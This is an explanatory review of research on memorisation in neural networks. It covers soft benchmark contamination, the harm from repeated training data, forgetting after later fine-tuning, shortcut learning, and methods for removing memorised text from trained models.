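A small number of distinct questions can be enough when the training text also shows how to solve them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on half of each of three benchmarks, adding worked reasoning from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to each question. The table shows the percentage-point gains from training on exact copies of the questions.

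| Benchmark | Questions used in training | Unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | about 20 | about 20 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| MBPP (short programming tasks) | 17 | 9 |

The MuSR training set had only 125 questions, yet the gain carried over in full. On MBPP, training on reworded questions raised scores by 7 points on the unseen half and by 2 points on the half that had been reworded, so memorised answers cannot explain the gain.

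Spiesberger and colleagues call the generalisation shallow because scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve. But their comparison benchmarks were imperfect. The one for MuSR was so hard that the model scored close to chance before and after training, and the one for logic puzzles consisted of science questions.

The worked reasoning probably explains much of the contrast with *Hubble*. Unlike a bare answer, a worked solution to one question shows steps that also apply to another. Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned a finished model almost entirely on worked solutions, while the inserted text in *Hubble* made up less than 0.1% of pretraining.

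### When repeated text does damage

Repeated text can also make a model worse at predicting other text. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens. 90% of the tokens appeared once, and the other 10% came from a smaller set that was repeated. When this set was 0.1% of the data and appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as a model half its size trained without the repetition.

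Repeating a larger set a few times or a tiny set thousands of times did much less harm. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage peaks when the repeated set is small enough to memorise but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity.

Repeated data damaged copying, a general skill that does not depend on what the text is about, more than it damaged overall text prediction. The copying test used eleven copies of the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* in a row, where a good model should predict the later copies almost perfectly. When 3% of the training data was repeated the most harmful number of times, some models copied only as well as ordinary models a third of their size, although their loss on general text matched that of models at most 15% smaller. Repeated data also damaged induction heads, parts of the model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict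 whatever followed it.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran a newer version of this experiment in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, again with 10% repeated tokens but with an amount of training suited to each model's size. At the most harmful number of repeats, their largest model, with 344 million parameters, performed only as well as a model trained without repeats on 67% of the compute. If the model had simply learned nothing from the repeated tokens, only about 10% of the compute would have been wasted, so the repetition did active harm. The 67% figure depends on a curve fitted to only six training runs, and the researchers consider it less reliable than their finding that the harm peaks at a particular number of repeats.

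Larger models reached the peak after fewer repeats, at about 155 with 344 million parameters compared with about 1,400 with 34 million. This may be a downside of the better retention that Huang and colleagues found in larger models. A model that retains more from each exposure needs fewer copies to memorise a text, so it can start wasting capacity on duplicates earlier. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) likewise reports that the harm from repetition rises faster in larger models, but also that models still learn something useful from repeated tokens.

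These experiments are a poor test of Feldman's claim, because a passage repeated 100 times is not a rare case. Its memorisation score under his definition would be close to zero, since removing one copy leaves 99 others. The damage comes from storing the exact wording of text that the model has already had many chances to learn from. However, duplicates and rare cases are stored in the same parameters, so storing duplicates may leave less room for rare cases.

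The amount and kind of repeated text matter too. The insertions in *Hubble* had no clear effect on general benchmarks. Repetition can even help when the repeated text is of a kind that is otherwise scarce. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) mixed a few simple children's stories into a large collection of web text and found that repeating them improved predictions on other stories. Charton and Kempe's arithmetic models also needed repetition to learn their tasks, but too much stopped them from learning.

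### Repeated solutions and later training

Some harm from repetition appears only when a model is later trained on something else. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) compared three ways of fine-tuning a nine-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. Each version trained on 4,480 solutions, counting repeats. The drilled model used 579 solutions about eight times each, while the once-trained model used 4,480 different ones. The fresh-solution model trained on the same problems as the drilled model, and just as often, but with a new solution each time.

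The solutions were stored in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. Sheikh then trained the same adapter on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics, either for one epoch or in a shorter test with a higher learning rate. The table shows accuracy on unseen mathematics problems when the model had to reason before answering.

| Model | Before later training | After one epoch of instructions | After the high-rate test |
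|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| Once-trained | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

The fresh-solution model had no more problems to learn from than the drilled one, so the repeated wording must have caused the difference. Sheikh found that repetition had made the adapter's weights larger, so that each later update moved the model further. The weights may have grown because identical texts produce similar gradients, which add up instead of partly cancelling. That would fit the averaging account of how rules form, in which a repeated example adds the same noise again.

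The model could still reason. Five updates on solutions to other problems closed 98% of the gap after the high-rate test, and twenty updates on reasoning examples that contained almost no mathematics worked as well. Merging the adapter into the original weights and starting a new one prevented the loss during the epoch of training on instructions, but not in the high-rate test. The effect varied almost fivefold between sets of drilled problems.

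The base model could already solve about 95% of these problems, so the experiment measures how well models keep an existing skill. Sheikh also tested a new skill, multiplication in base 7. The drilled model initially reached 38% accuracy, against 66% for the once-trained model. After later training, the fresh-solution model lost the most accuracy, so fresh examples do not protect every skill from forgetting.

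### Memorising the exceptions to a shortcut

Memorising can also prevent a model from learning the right rule. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a classifier that has to distinguish cows from camels. In training, 90% of the animals appear on the expected background, with cows on grass and camels on sand. In the test, each animal is equally likely to appear on grass or sand.

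Suppose 900 of 1,000 training photographs fit the background pattern and 100 do not. The background is easier to learn than the animal's shape, so the model learns it first. If it uses only the background, its best predictions give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the 900 ordinary photographs and 0.1 on the 100 exceptions.

The push that each photograph gives to the model's weights is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. For the weight on the background, the ordinary photographs and the exceptions push in opposite directions and cancel out:

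$$900 \times 0.1 - 100 \times 0.9 = 0$$

For the weight on the animal's shape, all the photographs push in the same direction:

$$900 \times 0.1 + 100 \times 0.9 = 180$$

If the model cannot recognise individual photographs, this push makes it learn the animal's shape. But if it first memorises the exceptions from details such as a stray cloud or an oddly shaped rock, it can rely on the background more confidently for the rest. Once the model assigns every correct label a probability of 0.99, the push towards the shape is only $1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10$, and it shrinks further as the model becomes more confident.

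A model that learned the shape and one that memorised the exceptions both label all 1,000 training photographs correctly. On new photographs with the backgrounds evenly mixed, the first model is always right and the second is right only half the time. The second would still score 90% on a test with the same mix of backgrounds as the training set, so much of the problem could go unnoticed in an ordinary test.

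Bayat and colleagues prove that a linear classifier with a very large training set learns the true feature when the examples have no details specific to each one. With enough such details and a sufficiently strong background signal, it fits the training set perfectly but labels new examples by their background. Which solution it learns depends on how quickly it can learn each one, so memorisation does not always make it rely on the background.

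In the theorem, memorising one exception cannot help with another, because the details that identify each exception are random noise unrelated to those of any other. This rules out coupling, which is why Feldman would argue that a memorised image of a cow on sand should help with the next one. Real images fall between these two cases, since a small share of the memorised images in Feldman and Zhang's experiments did help with particular test images.

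Bayat and colleagues propose a training method that gives more weight to examples a model gets wrong when it has not trained on them. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 72.6% with ordinary training to 88.1%. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 90.4%, as one would expect if relying on the background gives the right answer for most of the test pictures. The method also gives exceptions to this shortcut more influence on training, so the improvement may not come only from reduced memorisation.

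### Removing memorisation from a trained model

If memorised text and general abilities use different parts of a model, researchers should be able to remove one without damaging the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried this on OLMo 2 7B. They split a weight matrix $W$ into simple components, each linking one input direction $v_j$ to one output direction $u_i$:

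$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$$

For each component, they estimated the curvature, which is how sharply the average loss on ordinary text rises when that component changes. The estimate is the product $\lambda_i \mu_j$, where $\mu_j$ measures how strongly text activates the component's input direction and $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the loss depends on its output direction. In parts of three late layers, they kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

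A memorised passage depends sharply on components that few other texts use. If a component has a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the others, its average curvature is 0.01, whereas a component with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1. Deleting components with low average curvature should therefore remove many individual memories while keeping the components that many texts share.

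After the edit, the model could reproduce only 3.4% of a set of training passages that it had reproduced almost perfectly before. The table shows how much of its original performance remained on different kinds of task.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
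| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The model could still find answers in a passage but was worse at recalling them, especially when the facts were rare. Its accuracy hardly changed on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the original on naming a company's chief executive. This fits the view that a rare fact needs its own storage, whereas reasoning from information in the prompt uses components that many tasks share.

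Arithmetic is harder to interpret. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model lost memorised sums or a general method of adding that uses only a few narrow components.

The edit also raised the model's loss on a separate collection of text by about 0.18 per token, so the deleted components were not used only for memorised passages. The survival of logical reasoning does not count against the accumulation claim, which allows a rule the model has fully learned to outlast the examples that helped to build it.

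Editing one image classifier to remove memorisation raised its accuracy on new pictures from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier had been trained on pictures of which 10% had random labels. After the edit, it gave the memorised wrong label for 3.5% of the mislabelled pictures, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%. It had evidently learned enough to recognise many of these pictures, but the memorised labels had overridden that knowledge.

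Ordinary text is harder to remove cleanly from a model than random material. Ghosal and colleagues trained a small model on 20,000 children's stories and repeated another 100 stories 128 times. In a second version, the repeated stories contained strings of random tokens. They looked for the neurons responsible for the memorised text and switched them off. This harmed general predictions more when the memorised text was ordinary, probably because the model had stored it in neurons it also used for other stories. *Hubble* reports a similar problem with three existing removal methods, which also weakened the model's memory of similar texts it was meant to keep.

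Ghosal and colleagues therefore tried to keep the two apart during training. In their main design, every text uses the same 70% of the neurons in certain layers. The rest form a pool of "memorisation sinks", and each text activates its own fixed selection of them. Texts that do not use a sink cannot overwrite what it has stored. Patterns common to many texts can still build up in the shared neurons, while details of a single text are more likely to survive in its sinks.

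Switching off the sinks after training raised loss on the repeated stories from nearly zero to about two thirds of its level in a model that had not memorised them. The model still predicted unseen stories about as well as an ordinarily trained model, and better than a model trained without the repeated stories. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between loss on memorised stories and loss on new ones.

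The benefit of the repeated stories therefore did not depend on keeping all of their exact wording. But some memorisation remained in the shared neurons, and predictions on children's stories are weak evidence of how well a model recalls facts or solves problems. To keep the two kinds of learning strictly apart, an earlier design let repeated stories update only a separate group of neurons, which made predictions on new stories worse. The shared neurons needed to learn from the repeated stories too, even though the model could later do without much of its memory of them.
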